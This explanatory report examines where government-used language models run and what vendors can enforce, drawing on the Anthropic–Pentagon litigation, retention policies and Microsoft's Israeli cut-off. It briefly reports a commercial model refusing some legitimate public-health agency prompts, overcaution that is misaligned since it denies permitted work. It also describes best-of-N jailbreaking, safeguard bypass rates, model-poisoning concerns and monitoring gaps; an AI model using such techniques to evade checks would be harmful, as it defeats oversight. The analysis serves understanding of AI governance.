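# Where government language models run, and what vendors can control: agency-hosted models and remote APIs

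## What it takes to run a language model, and who can hold each part

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Governments use these models to summarise reports, draft documents, write software and sort through intelligence, and they mostly get them from vendors, the companies that trained them. An agency can send its text to the vendor's computers, use a copy of the model that a different company hosts in a cloud built for government work, or run a copy on its own computers. The vendor normally has a usage policy, a set of written rules on what customers may do with the model. How far the vendor can enforce those rules depends heavily on whose computers the model runs on.

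In 2026 that dependence became the subject of litigation. Anthropic, which sells the Claude models, wanted to keep barring the US Department of Defense (which the present administration calls the Department of War) from using them for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The department wanted a contract term permitting all lawful uses. When Anthropic refused, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a legal finding that lets the government exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found the government's measures unlawful. In September a federal appeals court upheld the designation, as ABC News reported in *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Shortly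 before the appeal ruling, the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, said it had used two different laws and that there was a separate case on each. He also said that about 90% of the classified work had already moved to other vendors, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Much of the public evidence on how military agencies run a vendor's model comes from this litigation.

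### One prompt, from keyboard to answer

An analyst in a Defense Department office pastes a sensitive but unclassified report into a chat window and asks for a summary. The request and the pasted text together make up the prompt.

A prompt starts at the analyst's workstation, where the analyst proves their identity with a smart card called the Common Access Card. It then crosses the Defense Department's internal network to a cloud access point, a gateway to the cloud company's network. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which sets the department's rules for cloud services, requires both steps in its *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025). The prompt then passes through a "security stack" of firewalls, intrusion detectors and proxies. If the agency has rented bare infrastructure, it must arrange this stack and send the monitoring data to the department's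 cyber defenders. If it has bought a finished application, the cloud company supplies the stack. In both cases, the stack screens for attackers and does not check whether a request breaks a model vendor's rules.

The next part is the application server, which runs the chat program. It combines the prompt with earlier turns of the conversation and standing instructions from whoever built the tool, then sends the combined text to the model. If the model runs on the vendor's servers, the application reaches it through a remote API, an interface that accepts prompts over a network and returns answers. A classifier, a separate program that scores prompts or answers for prohibited use, may check the text before it reaches the model. Depending on how its operator sets it up, the classifier can block the exchange or only record the score.

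The inference server runs the model. Its memory holds the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced. The server splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses the weights to calculate how probable each token in the model's vocabulary is as the next one. It picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. This process is called inference, and whoever operates the servers is called the host.

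The weights are files, and anyone with a usable copy and enough hardware can run the model without asking the vendor. Ordinary inference does not change the weights, so the analyst's prompt leaves no trace in the model. The California court found that deployed Claude models are static and cannot change on their own. The lasting record is the log, which can include prompts, answers, user names, times and classifier scores. A second classifier may check the answer before it goes back through the gateway to the analyst's screen.

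Encryption protects some of this path. DISA wants stored data encrypted with keys that only the department controls, partly to make it harder for a cloud company's staff to read. If a cloud product cannot offer that, the officials responsible for the system must analyse the risk before moving any data in. Encrypting stored logs does not protect a prompt during inference, because the calculation ordinarily needs readable text in the server's memory. Whoever administers that server can read prompts during processing unless another technical measure prevents it.

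### Three questions inside "where does it run?"

People who ask where a model runs usually want to know who holds the weights, who operates the servers, and who can read the prompts and logs. When a member of the public uses a vendor's own app, the answer to all three is the vendor, but in government the answers often differ.

For example, Anthropic trained the Claude model used on the department's classified networks. Palantir, a defence software company, partnered with Anthropic to host Claude inside secure military networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Neither side in the lawsuit disputed that Anthropic's part in deployment ended with supplying the model. Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts or the risk scores that a monitor on the government version gives them. It has its own copy of the weights, but it cannot reach the machines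 that hold the other copy, and others keep the record of what users did with the model.

Confusing these questions has had practical consequences. In a March memorandum supporting the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable the model or alter its behaviour during military operations. That would be a fair concern if the model ran on Anthropic's own servers. But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing in the record to show how Anthropic could do this to a static copy on someone else's servers, and the government retreated from the claim that the company had backdoor access.

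### The approvals an agency needs

Before a federal agency can send data to a host, a senior official must grant an authority to operate. Under the definition of *authorization to operate* from NIST, the US standards institute, the official authorises a particular information system and explicitly accepts the risk that running it poses to the agency and the country. The approval covers the system and the protections around it, so a good model in a badly protected system does not qualify.

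The government's Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) checks commercial cloud services against a common set of security requirements. Agencies can then reuse the evidence instead of each examining every service from scratch. A "FedRAMP authorization" never meant that the risk had been accepted for all agencies, but many people in and out of government thought it did. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* therefore replaces the term with "FedRAMP Certification". It also replaces the Low, Moderate and High levels with lettered classes.

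FedRAMP (2026) explained in July that Class A is an entry tier, Class B corresponds to Low and Class C to Moderate. FedRAMP matches Class D to High, and planned to pilot it in late 2026 and open it formally in early 2027. The rules behind the change become mandatory for everyone on 1 January 2027, according to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026), so official documents will keep mixing old and new names for some time. In August 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's purchasing agency, announced with FedRAMP that AI chat services for routine use by federal workers would get priority. GSA (2025) limited this priority to enterprise products that could meet the requirements within two months.

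The Defense Department adds its own requirements to FedRAMP's. A cloud service that meets both receives a provisional authorization, which allows the provider to host defence work up to a stated impact level. Each system built on that service still needs its own authority to operate. DISA uses FedRAMP Moderate as the minimum for ordinary systems and requires High for national security systems and for information classified up to Secret.

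DISA's guide includes Impact Levels 2, 4, 5 and 6, while other policies cover missions above Secret. Officials also refer to an Impact Level 7, which Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes as "a semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems.

| Level | Information | Connection |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Unclassified, with no special controls | The cloud company's own internet connection |
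| 4 | Controlled unclassified information | The department's cloud access point |
| 5 | Controlled information needing more protection, and unclassified national security systems | The department's cloud access point |
| 6 | Classified, up to Secret | Secret networks only, or a standalone cloud |
| "7" | The most highly classified systems | Outside DISA's guide |

The department already divides its AI tools by these levels. GenAI.mil, its chat portal for more than three million service members, civilian staff and contractors, handles unclassified work at Level 5. The portal offered Google's Gemini first and added OpenAI's ChatGPT and the Grok model on 31 August, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. For classified work, the department announced agreements with eight firms in May, covering Levels 6 and 7. Some of the eight were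 still settling contract details, however, and Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) reported that it was unclear when any of the models would be available.

### Why classified data cannot go to an ordinary commercial API

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the government-wide system for classifying and safeguarding national security information. Secret and Top Secret are its two highest levels. People may see information at these levels only if they have a clearance and a need to know it, and the machines that carry it are on separate networks. The Defense Department's main Secret network is SIPRNet, the Secret Internet Protocol Router Network. Top Secret material travels mainly on the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System.

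A commercial API fails almost every requirement for handling Secret data. According to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*, Level 6 information has to stay on dedicated cloud infrastructure in buildings approved for classified processing. That infrastructure counts as an enclave of SIPRNet and may connect only to that network. Federal tenants can share hardware with one another if software keeps them apart, but they must be physically separated from everyone else, including state and local governments. Citizenship rules limit which of the cloud company's staff may have access. An ordinary API takes requests from the public internet on machines that serve all sorts of customers, and a SIPRNet workstation normally has no route to it.

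A vendor's security clearance does not allow its public API to handle classified data. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, which let it support classified projects, but the servers behind its public API were still not approved for classified data. To work with that data, the model has to run where the data is kept. Microsoft offers a cloud for this purpose, Azure Government Secret, which has three regions more than 500 miles apart, a direct connection to SIPRNet, and cleared US citizens as operators. Some systems go further and are air-gapped, with no outside network connection.

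### Three arrangements, five means of enforcement

In the vendor-hosted arrangement, the agency sends prompts through a remote API to servers the vendor operates. In a government cloud, a third company runs the vendor's model in a separate part of its cloud accredited for government data. National security agencies have used Claude Gov, the version Anthropic made for them, in this way. In self-hosting, the agency runs the model on machines it controls, using either an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, or weights supplied by a vendor.

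You can't tell from an accreditation level which of these an agency has chosen. Google is both a model vendor and a cloud company, and Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization* reaches Level 5, so a vendor-hosted model can run in a government-approved cloud. When an agency rents infrastructure, the cloud company owns the hardware, but the agency may install and administer everything that runs the model. To the model vendor, this looks much more like self-hosting.

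A vendor has five means of making its restrictions hold:

- Trained refusals: the vendor trains the model to decline certain requests, so the restriction sits in the weights and travels with them.
- Run-time filters and review: classifiers check prompts and answers as they pass, and people look at what the classifiers flag. Someone with access to the traffic has to operate them.
- Contract terms: the customer promises not to do certain things, and the vendor needs some way of learning that the customer has broken the promise.
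- Control of updates and access: the vendor withholds new versions or closes the account.
- Technical locks: the weights run only on approved hardware, or only with the vendor's continuing permission.

Vendors usually combine several safeguards because each one sometimes fails. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this approach defence-in-depth, and reports tests in which sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. The commercial version of Claude combines training, real-time safeguards and a usage policy. Only some of these protections carry over to the version Anthropic supplies to national security agencies.

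## Prompts sent to servers the vendor operates

When a model runs on the vendor's servers, every prompt reaches the vendor before the model answers it. This gives the vendor its best chance to see what an agency is doing and to stop it. An agency can connect its own software to the remote API, or its staff can sign in to the vendor's web product.

### What the vendor receives

An API request includes a key, a string of characters that links it to a customer's account. The vendor therefore knows which organisation sent the request and who pays for it, as well as its time and length. The vendor may not know who typed the prompt, because hundreds of analysts at an agency can share one key. In a web product, each person normally signs in, so the vendor also has the names or email addresses of individual staff.

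In its developer documentation, OpenAI distinguishes customer content, such as prompts and answers, from "system data", which includes account information, profiles of people who use the service directly, usage statistics, billing records and support requests. Most of the privacy options that vendors sell apply only to content, so a vendor that keeps no prompts can still see, for example, that a ministry's use tripled on the night of a crisis.

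Agencies outside the United States often want their data to stay in their own country. OpenAI offers ten storage regions, but it promises to run the model within the region in only three of them: the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates. In the other seven, which include the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, it stores content in the region but may process it elsewhere. System data can leave the region in all ten.

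### How long the vendor keeps it

The retention periods below are the defaults for commercial customers. Anthropic's come from its pages *How long do you store my organization's data?* and *API and data retention*, and OpenAI's come from its developer documentation.

| Data | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API prompts and answers | Up to 30 days, in abuse-monitoring logs | Up to 30 days |
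| Prompts and answers flagged as misuse | Longer if needed to prevent harm | Up to 2 years |
| Classifier scores | In the same 30-day logs | Up to 7 years for flagged chats |
| Files the customer uploads | Until deletion or an expiry date | Until deletion or an expiry date |

Anthropic's two pages differ slightly on retention of ordinary API traffic. Its developer documentation gives a stricter default, with conversation content kept only for the company's most capable models. An agency planning for the worst case would assume 30 days of retention. Web products keep much more because users expect to reopen old conversations. Anthropic keeps data from enterprise customers of its web product indefinitely unless the customer sets a retention period.

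Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled route, for example after an automated system has flagged something. Each access goes into a log that the reviewers cannot alter. Anthropic wrote these rules for customers whose conversations it had not previously retained and who were likely to object to the change.

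### What zero data retention removes

Under zero data retention, the vendor promises not to store prompts or answers after returning the answer. Its servers still handle readable text and run automatic checks on it. Customers have to ask for the arrangement. OpenAI approves each customer individually and makes them responsible for ensuring that their own users follow its policies. Anthropic enables it for one organisation at a time, so a department that has it cannot assume that a new sub-account has it too.

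The promise does not cover every feature or product. At both companies, some features, including file storage and large batches of requests, work only by storing data. If an analyst uses one of them, the ordinary retention rules apply to that data, and Anthropic warns customers not to rely on the API to block the request. The promise also excludes Anthropic's usual web interfaces for teams and enterprises.

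Zero data retention also has exceptions for suspected misuse. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a session, the company may keep the text for up to two years. OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse so that staff can review them. In cases of severe risk, it can also use a broader power, called Safety Retention, to withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models. Staff may then read content that the classifiers flag. OpenAI has to notify the customer in writing beforehand. A vendor with this power could therefore regain access to the traffic of an agency it suspected of misuse, but the agency would know in advance.

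In June 2026 Anthropic made 30-day retention a condition of using its most capable models, at the time Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company argued that some attacks become visible only across many requests. One example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one gets through. State-sponsored espionage can also look harmless when each request is viewed alone.

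In August, OpenAI announced a different approach, which Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts with Anthropic's policy. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that OpenAI's existing checks looked at each interaction separately and could miss a pattern. OpenAI's new system, Private Safety Processing, leaves the content on infrastructure the customer controls. Automated software looks for patterns across related interactions and sends OpenAI only the category and severity of a suspected problem. OpenAI's staff do not see the text, even after a flag, unless the customer chooses to share it.

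Anthropic then changed its approach, and *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar system, designed with more than 100 customers, some of them in the public sector. Customers can store the monitoring data in their own cloud account, encrypted with keys they hold. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as cyberattacks or stolen passwords. Flags go to the customer's staff, and Anthropic does not require review by its own employees.

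Both systems suit a bank that worries about a stolen password or a rogue employee. They are less useful to a vendor that suspects the customer itself. If an agency's leaders ordered the prohibited use, a flag sent to the agency would only reach people who already know about it. OpenAI would at least receive a category and a severity, which is enough to start asking questions.

Government contracts can loosen usage rules as well as logging. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* allows the company to tailor its restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers. It gives the example of allowing carefully selected agencies to use its models for foreign intelligence analysis, but keeps the bans on uses such as disinformation campaigns, weapons design and domestic surveillance. Monitoring is also lighter. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found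 that the monitor that scores prompts on Claude Gov cannot block anything.

### From a flag to a closed account

On its own servers, a vendor can take enforcement through four steps:

1. **Automatic check.** A classifier scores the exchange and may block it. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, running into a block does not in itself mean that the user broke a rule.
2. **Flag.** The system marks an exchange as a possible violation. At Anthropic this can extend storage from 30 days to two years.
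3. **Review.** A person reads the exchange and decides whether it is misuse or a false alarm.
4. **Response.** Anthropic may warn the customer, throttle the account (slow down its requests), limit it, suspend it or terminate it.

The policy does not commit Anthropic to trying the milder responses first or to following any other order. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. That total is a poor guide to how it would treat a ministry with a negotiated contract, since a company can ban an anonymous account in seconds and lose almost nothing.

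Under zero data retention, the vendor can't compare new prompts with earlier ones, and a reviewer has nothing to read unless one of the exceptions applies. The automatic check still works, because it needs the text only while the server is processing it. The vendor can also still suspend an agency, because it controls the account. Appeals become harder, because an agency that wants to show a flag was mistaken has to hand over the content it wanted to keep private.

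These gaps matter especially for governments, because some of the uses that vendors most want to prevent depend on scale. Summarising the transcript of one phone call is ordinary police work, but doing so for a million people who are not suspected of anything is mass surveillance. Each request may look the same in both cases, so a classifier that checks one request at a time has little evidence to distinguish them. The vendor may still notice the volume, since usage statistics are kept even under zero retention, but a tax office processing letters could send just as many requests.

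### How Microsoft cut off an Israeli military unit

The best-documented case of a company cutting off a government customer mid-contract involves cloud storage as well as AI. Microsoft sold software, Azure cloud services and Azure AI services, including language translation, to Israel's defence ministry. Azure is Microsoft's commercial cloud, so Microsoft operated the servers. The ministry had to follow Microsoft's AI code of conduct and the same terms of service as other customers.

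Employees and members of the public had asked whether the military used these products to harm civilians in Gaza. In May, Microsoft (2025) answered that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence of this after interviewing dozens of employees and examining documents. Microsoft also acknowledged that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers, and that it had no view of the Israeli government cloud that other companies supplied.

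On 6 August 2025 The Guardian published much more specific allegations, which The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) summarises. Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, had reportedly used a segregated area of Azure since 2022 to store recordings of Palestinian phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank. The system reportedly captured millions of calls a day. Leaked Microsoft documents referred to 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data on servers in the Netherlands, though it was unclear how much of this belonged to Unit 8200. Intelligence sources told The Guardian that officers had used the calls to prepare airstrikes.

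Microsoft's standard terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. On 15 August the company announced a second review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from a consulting firm. Microsoft and the outside firms worked from Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and did not open the ministry's files.

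On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's account, including the ministry's consumption of Azure storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled the subscriptions through which the ministry used particular cloud storage and AI services. Smith acknowledged that The Guardian's reporting drew partly on outside sources with information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments.

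The cut-off was narrow. Microsoft kept its cybersecurity work for Israel, and many of the ministry's other agreements continued, including licences for Windows and Office. The ministry had a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms, according to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. It could also move its data elsewhere. The Guardian reported that, after the August article, the data appeared to have left the country where Microsoft stored it, and that Unit 8200 had planned to move it to Amazon Web Services. The ministry had notice and a working account for the seven weeks between the article and the announcement of the cut-off.

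Covington later finished its review without changing its findings. In May 2026, digital rights and human rights groups, including EFF, wrote to Microsoft asking it to publish them. Microsoft released a closing summary on 4 June (Davies and Abraham, 2026, *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures*). The company promised stricter checks before it signs national security contracts, closer oversight of security clearances in some countries, and a channel for employees to report concerns anonymously. The summary does not describe the contents of the stored files because nobody involved in the review had looked at them.

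Microsoft's headquarters may also have had trouble finding out what its Israeli subsidiary was doing. The subsidiary's country manager, Alon Haimovich, left after an internal investigation into the local office's work with the ministry, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*. The investigation partly concerned whether the office had been open enough with headquarters about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems.

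Microsoft ran the servers, so it could switch the services off, and it did so without reading any files. Finding the problem was much harder. According to The Guardian, the storage had been going on for about three years, and Microsoft's first review missed it. Billing records helped confirm the story after reporters told the company what to look for. Without a leak, a vendor with similar privacy commitments might never have started a second review.

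### The Nimbus contract

Israel's contract with Google and Amazon reportedly rules out this kind of cut-off. Under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal signed in 2021, the two companies provide cloud services and machine learning tools from data centres inside Israel. The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink* draws on Israeli finance ministry documents that The Guardian obtained, including the final contract, and on sources who knew about the talks. It reports two unusual demands: the companies may not restrict how Israel uses their products, even if that use breaches their terms of service, and they must secretly tell Israel if a foreign court orders them to hand over its data.

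EFF separately reported that the deal bars Google and Amazon from refusing service to particular government bodies, including the military. If these reports are right, the two companies have the same technical ability as Microsoft to disable an account, but have agreed in advance not to use it. Microsoft had no Nimbus contract, and Globes reported that this left it more exposed than its competitors. Microsoft could act under its standard terms, which also gave the ministry a reason to prefer Google and Amazon. Defence IT units have since moved large parts of their cloud infrastructure to those two companies.

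Google has described the arrangement differently. Before the contract terms became public, reporters asked the company how work with arms makers fitted its claim that Nimbus does not involve weapons. The Intercept's *Israel’s leading arms makers required to use Google, Amazon cloud services* reports a spokesperson's reply that Nimbus covers work by government ministries on Google's commercial cloud, and that the ministries agree to comply with its terms of service and acceptable use policy. She added that the work was not directed at highly sensitive, classified or military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence. Amazon declined to comment.

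Google's statement and the reported contract could both be accurate. A ministry can agree to follow a policy while the contract stops the company from suspending the ministry for breaking it. The company would then have no practical way to act on a breach by itself.

### Why an agency might accept this, or refuse

A vendor's ability to cut off access is a risk for agencies to plan for. Officials may need the service during an emergency, and they may disagree with the vendor about what uses are acceptable. Hegseth told Anthropic at a February 2026 meeting that the Defense Department had other vendors who "would never hold any veto power over" it.

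Foreign agencies face an additional problem, because the vendor must obey its own government's orders. In June 2026 the Trump administration declared Anthropic's most advanced models a security risk and banned access for all users outside the United States. Anthropic then halted access, according to Good Morning America's *Anthropic halts access to powerful AI model* (2026). A foreign ministry could have lost the model even if it had followed every rule in its contract. By September Anthropic was again offering Fable 5 to business customers, but an agency that relies on a tool every day cannot plan around a gap of unknown length. American agencies can also lose access by order of their own government, as they did when President Trump told them to stop using Anthropic's products.

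Interruptions can also have more ordinary causes. If the vendor's servers or the agency's connection to them fails, work stops and the agency has to wait for someone else to fix the problem. Vendors also decide when to retire their products. OpenAI shut down its video generation API on 24 September 2026, and any customer that had built on it had to find a replacement.

Safeguards designed for the general public can interfere with legitimate government work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. The prompts are not public, but questions about dangerous pathogens, for example, could look suspicious coming from anyone else. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission. The California court found nothing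 to suggest that the agency was unhappy with the result.

Stored prompts can reveal what an agency is investigating or negotiating, and the vendor's government may be able to demand them. In national security cases, US authorities can use the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to request content from Anthropic, and national security letters to request limited information about a user's identity. Anthropic reported between 0 and 99 such demands for 2024, affecting between 0 and 99 accounts. US agencies can also ask it to preserve data for 90 days, well past the usual deletion date. Under zero data retention, the company has no stored prompts to hand over, but it still has account and billing records, which may be enough to show which foreign ministry was using the model heavily and when.

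Vendor hosting is still by far the easiest arrangement for an agency to use. The agency does not have to buy specialised processors, hire people to run them or protect model weights from theft. It can start using a new model as soon as the vendor makes it available and approves the account. Installing models on restricted networks takes longer, and the Defense Department's eight classified deals had no clear start date.

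Many agencies will reasonably decide that this convenience is worth the exposure for drafting, translation and other routine unclassified work, particularly if they can switch vendors quickly. GenAI.mil already offers models from three companies, so its users could switch to another company's models if one withdrew. A small foreign ministry that has built its systems around a single American API would face much more disruption if it lost access.

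## Government clouds run by a third company

In a government cloud, the vendor gives a copy of its model to a cloud company, so an agency can use the model without sending prompts to the vendor. Often a contractor such as Palantir builds the software that staff see, so the vendor, cloud company, contractor and agency can all have a part in producing one answer. The vendor's usage policy still formally applies, but the vendor depends on the other companies to check compliance.

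### Amazon Bedrock

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out models from many vendors through a service called Bedrock. According to AWS's *Data protection*, the company keeps a separate "Model Deployment Account" for each vendor in every region where Bedrock is available. AWS owns and operates these accounts, and vendors cannot access them. When a vendor delivers a model, AWS copies the software that runs it into the account. The weights are therefore on AWS's machines, and the vendor has no access to logs, prompts or answers.

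AWS says its own operators also ordinarily cannot see customers' content in Bedrock, which it calls a "zero operator access" service, but *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* sets out exceptions. Automated systems may look for use that breaks AWS's rules or the vendor's. If they find a possible violation, AWS may email the account holder to ask about it. If a customer breaks the rules or does not reply, AWS may suspend its access to one model or to all of Bedrock.

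A vendor on Bedrock thus relies on AWS to monitor use and suspend customers, which the vendor would do itself on its own servers. A cloud company may be less willing than the vendor to suspend an agency for breaking the vendor's rules, because doing so risks the cloud company's own business with that agency, which may be worth far more than the model.

How much AWS stores depends on the model. With most models, customers can choose zero data retention. For OpenAI's models, apart from the open-weight ones, AWS keeps exchanges for up to 30 days if a classifier has flagged them. For Claude Fable 5 and its successors, 5.1 and 5.2, it keeps all prompts and answers for up to 30 days, and AWS employees may read them. If a customer's settings forbid retention, Bedrock rejects any request to those three models.

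Anthropic sets this condition and originally required more. In June 2026, customers using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 on Bedrock had to turn on a setting that sent prompts and answers to Anthropic, which kept them for 30 days and could have people review them. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) pointed out that the data had stayed inside AWS for every earlier model. AWS has since taken over the review. Under the current terms in AWS's *Data retention*, AWS does not share content with any vendor, and the old setting no longer sends anything.

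Within a few months, Anthropic obtained and then gave up a right to see prompts on Bedrock, though the model ran on AWS's servers throughout. Third-party hosting keeps a vendor from seeing prompts only as long as the host and the vendor agree that it should. An agency that wants to keep prompts from the vendor can require this in its own contract. It can also use AWS's administrative controls to block every setting except zero retention across the organisation, so that no team can opt in to a looser one.

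The same conditions apply to government customers. On 1 September, AWS (2026) made Fable 5.1 available in GovCloud, its separate US cloud for government and regulated industries. Anthropic classes it as a "Covered Model", so extra rules on retention, safety review and access apply wherever AWS offers it. Customers who qualify for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the programme that lets them hold the monitoring data themselves, have zero retention until 31 December 2026. After that, the 30-day retention rule applies to them too, and AWS plans to let them use their own storage and encryption keys.

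### Microsoft and Google

Microsoft runs OpenAI's models in its own data centres through the Azure OpenAI service. The service does not connect to any system that OpenAI operates, so OpenAI cannot access the prompts, although it has its own copy of the weights. When Microsoft first opened the service to US government customers in 2023, the models ran in its commercial cloud. Microsoft said at the time that applications and stored data stayed in Azure Government and that only queries crossed to the commercial cloud, over an encrypted link. Microsoft now offers the service within Azure Government, with some features missing.

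Abuse monitoring is one of the features Microsoft has cut back in Azure Government. In the commercial service, a content filter scores prompts and answers in real time, and Microsoft blocks material above a set threshold. A separate monitoring system looks for misuse and can send examples to human reviewers. Commercial customers with sensitive data can apply to change the monitoring, although Microsoft warns that it may detect abuse less accurately without human review. In Azure Government, some monitoring features are off for all customers, and Microsoft makes the customer responsible for "reasonable technical and operational measures" to detect and limit any use that breaks its terms.

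An agency on Azure Government therefore does some of its own monitoring. This is a sensible way to catch an employee who uses the system to look up a former spouse, but it does not alert OpenAI or Microsoft to a use that the agency's leadership has approved.

Google supplies both the cloud and the model for its government product, Gemini for Government. Because Google trained the model and also holds the weights and the prompts, it could in principle enforce its rules in every way a vendor can on its own servers. Any barrier between its model developers and an agency's prompts has to come from Google's internal controls or its contract with the agency.

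A vendor with access to the traffic may still choose not to use that access to restrict a customer. By February 2026, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the developer of Grok, had all agreed to do their unclassified work for the Defense Department without the guardrails that apply to ordinary users, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*.

| | Amazon Bedrock | Azure OpenAI (Azure Government) | Gemini for Government |
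|---|---|---|---|
| Where the weights sit | In an account AWS owns | In Microsoft's data centres | In Google's cloud |
| Can the vendor see prompts? | No, under current terms | No | Host and vendor are the same company |
| Who looks for abuse? | AWS, with human review for the newest Claude models | Microsoft in part, the agency for the rest | Google or the agency, with no separate host |

### Claude Gov after the handover

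US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Since March 2025 the Defense Department has used Claude Gov through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Albergotti (2026), in *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift*, identifies Amazon's Top Secret cloud and Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform as two routes to Claude for classified work. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, lists intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation among the uses.

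The August order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes how one of these models is delivered and tested. Anthropic trains the model and gives it to the department or to a main contractor. The cloud companies and the department then run security tests and their own evaluations before approving it for operational use. The testers give the model prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with those of other models and people. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests, but it responds to feedback and requests from the department.

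After approval, Anthropic cannot access the model, alter it or shut it down. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which goes through the same tests. The department decides when to put the replacement into service.

The monitor on Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt but cannot block an answer, and Anthropic cannot see the scores or the prompts. Even a very high score has no effect unless someone at the agency or its contractors looks at the record and decides to act.

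Some of the training that shapes Claude's answers, including what it refuses, carries over with the weights. Anthropic relies on its usage policy for everything else. The companies that run the department's platforms agreed to a version less restrictive than the commercial one. As of January 2026, this version allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court called the policy a "purely contractual limit" that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing.

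Most of these technical facts come from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public sector business. He is not a neutral witness, since the company's case depended on showing that it had no secret access. But the government submitted nothing to contradict his account and used his description of the testing in its own argument. Anthropic also told the federal appeals court in Washington that it had no "kill switch" for deployed models, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Together, these statements are good evidence about what the company can do after it hands a model over.

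The evidence is less reassuring about what a vendor could do before delivering a model. The government's lawyers argued that Anthropic might secretly change a model's behaviour at that stage. Michael had similarly worried on a podcast that a rogue developer could "poison the model". The court replied that many defence IT suppliers could try the same thing, and that the government had offered no evidence that its tests would miss it. Even so, tests on sample prompts can't rule out behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances, so a department that accepts a model from any vendor is trusting that vendor to some extent.

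### Palantir's place in the middle

The Defense Department used Claude mainly through Palantir, which became a partner of Claude's developer, Anthropic, in 2024. "It's our stack that runs the LLMs," Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said in an interview reported in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was ‘never a sense’ AI products* (Mathews, 2026). LLMs are large language models, and a stack is the set of programs that work together to deliver a service.

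People at Palantir told Albergotti that a language model usually makes up only 10% to 20% of a custom Palantir application. The rest is Palantir's own software, which often uses the model to make a program easier to operate or to search data. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, similarly told Scientific American that Claude sat on top of existing software and appeared only in certain places. She said it had no connection to anything that could act on the outside world, such as a weapon.

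This makes it harder for a vendor to judge how an agency is using its model. In an application like this, the contractor's software can control which documents go to the model and what happens to the answer. Even a vendor that could read every prompt might misunderstand the operation, because a request to summarise ten messages might not show whether the summary will end up in a budget report or a target list.

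The contractor can also replace the vendor. In March, Karp said Palantir's products would probably work with other language models in future (Bloomberg, *Palantir Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat*, 2026). By September, Michael had told reporters that all the Palantir work had moved off Claude "months ago", according to Vincent.

### The question about the Maduro raid

In early January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid. Albergotti reported that officials monitoring the operation had Claude on their screens, but judged that it played no meaningful role in the capture. A conversation soon afterwards between Anthropic and Palantir became one of the government's grievances against Anthropic, though the participants disagree about what was said.

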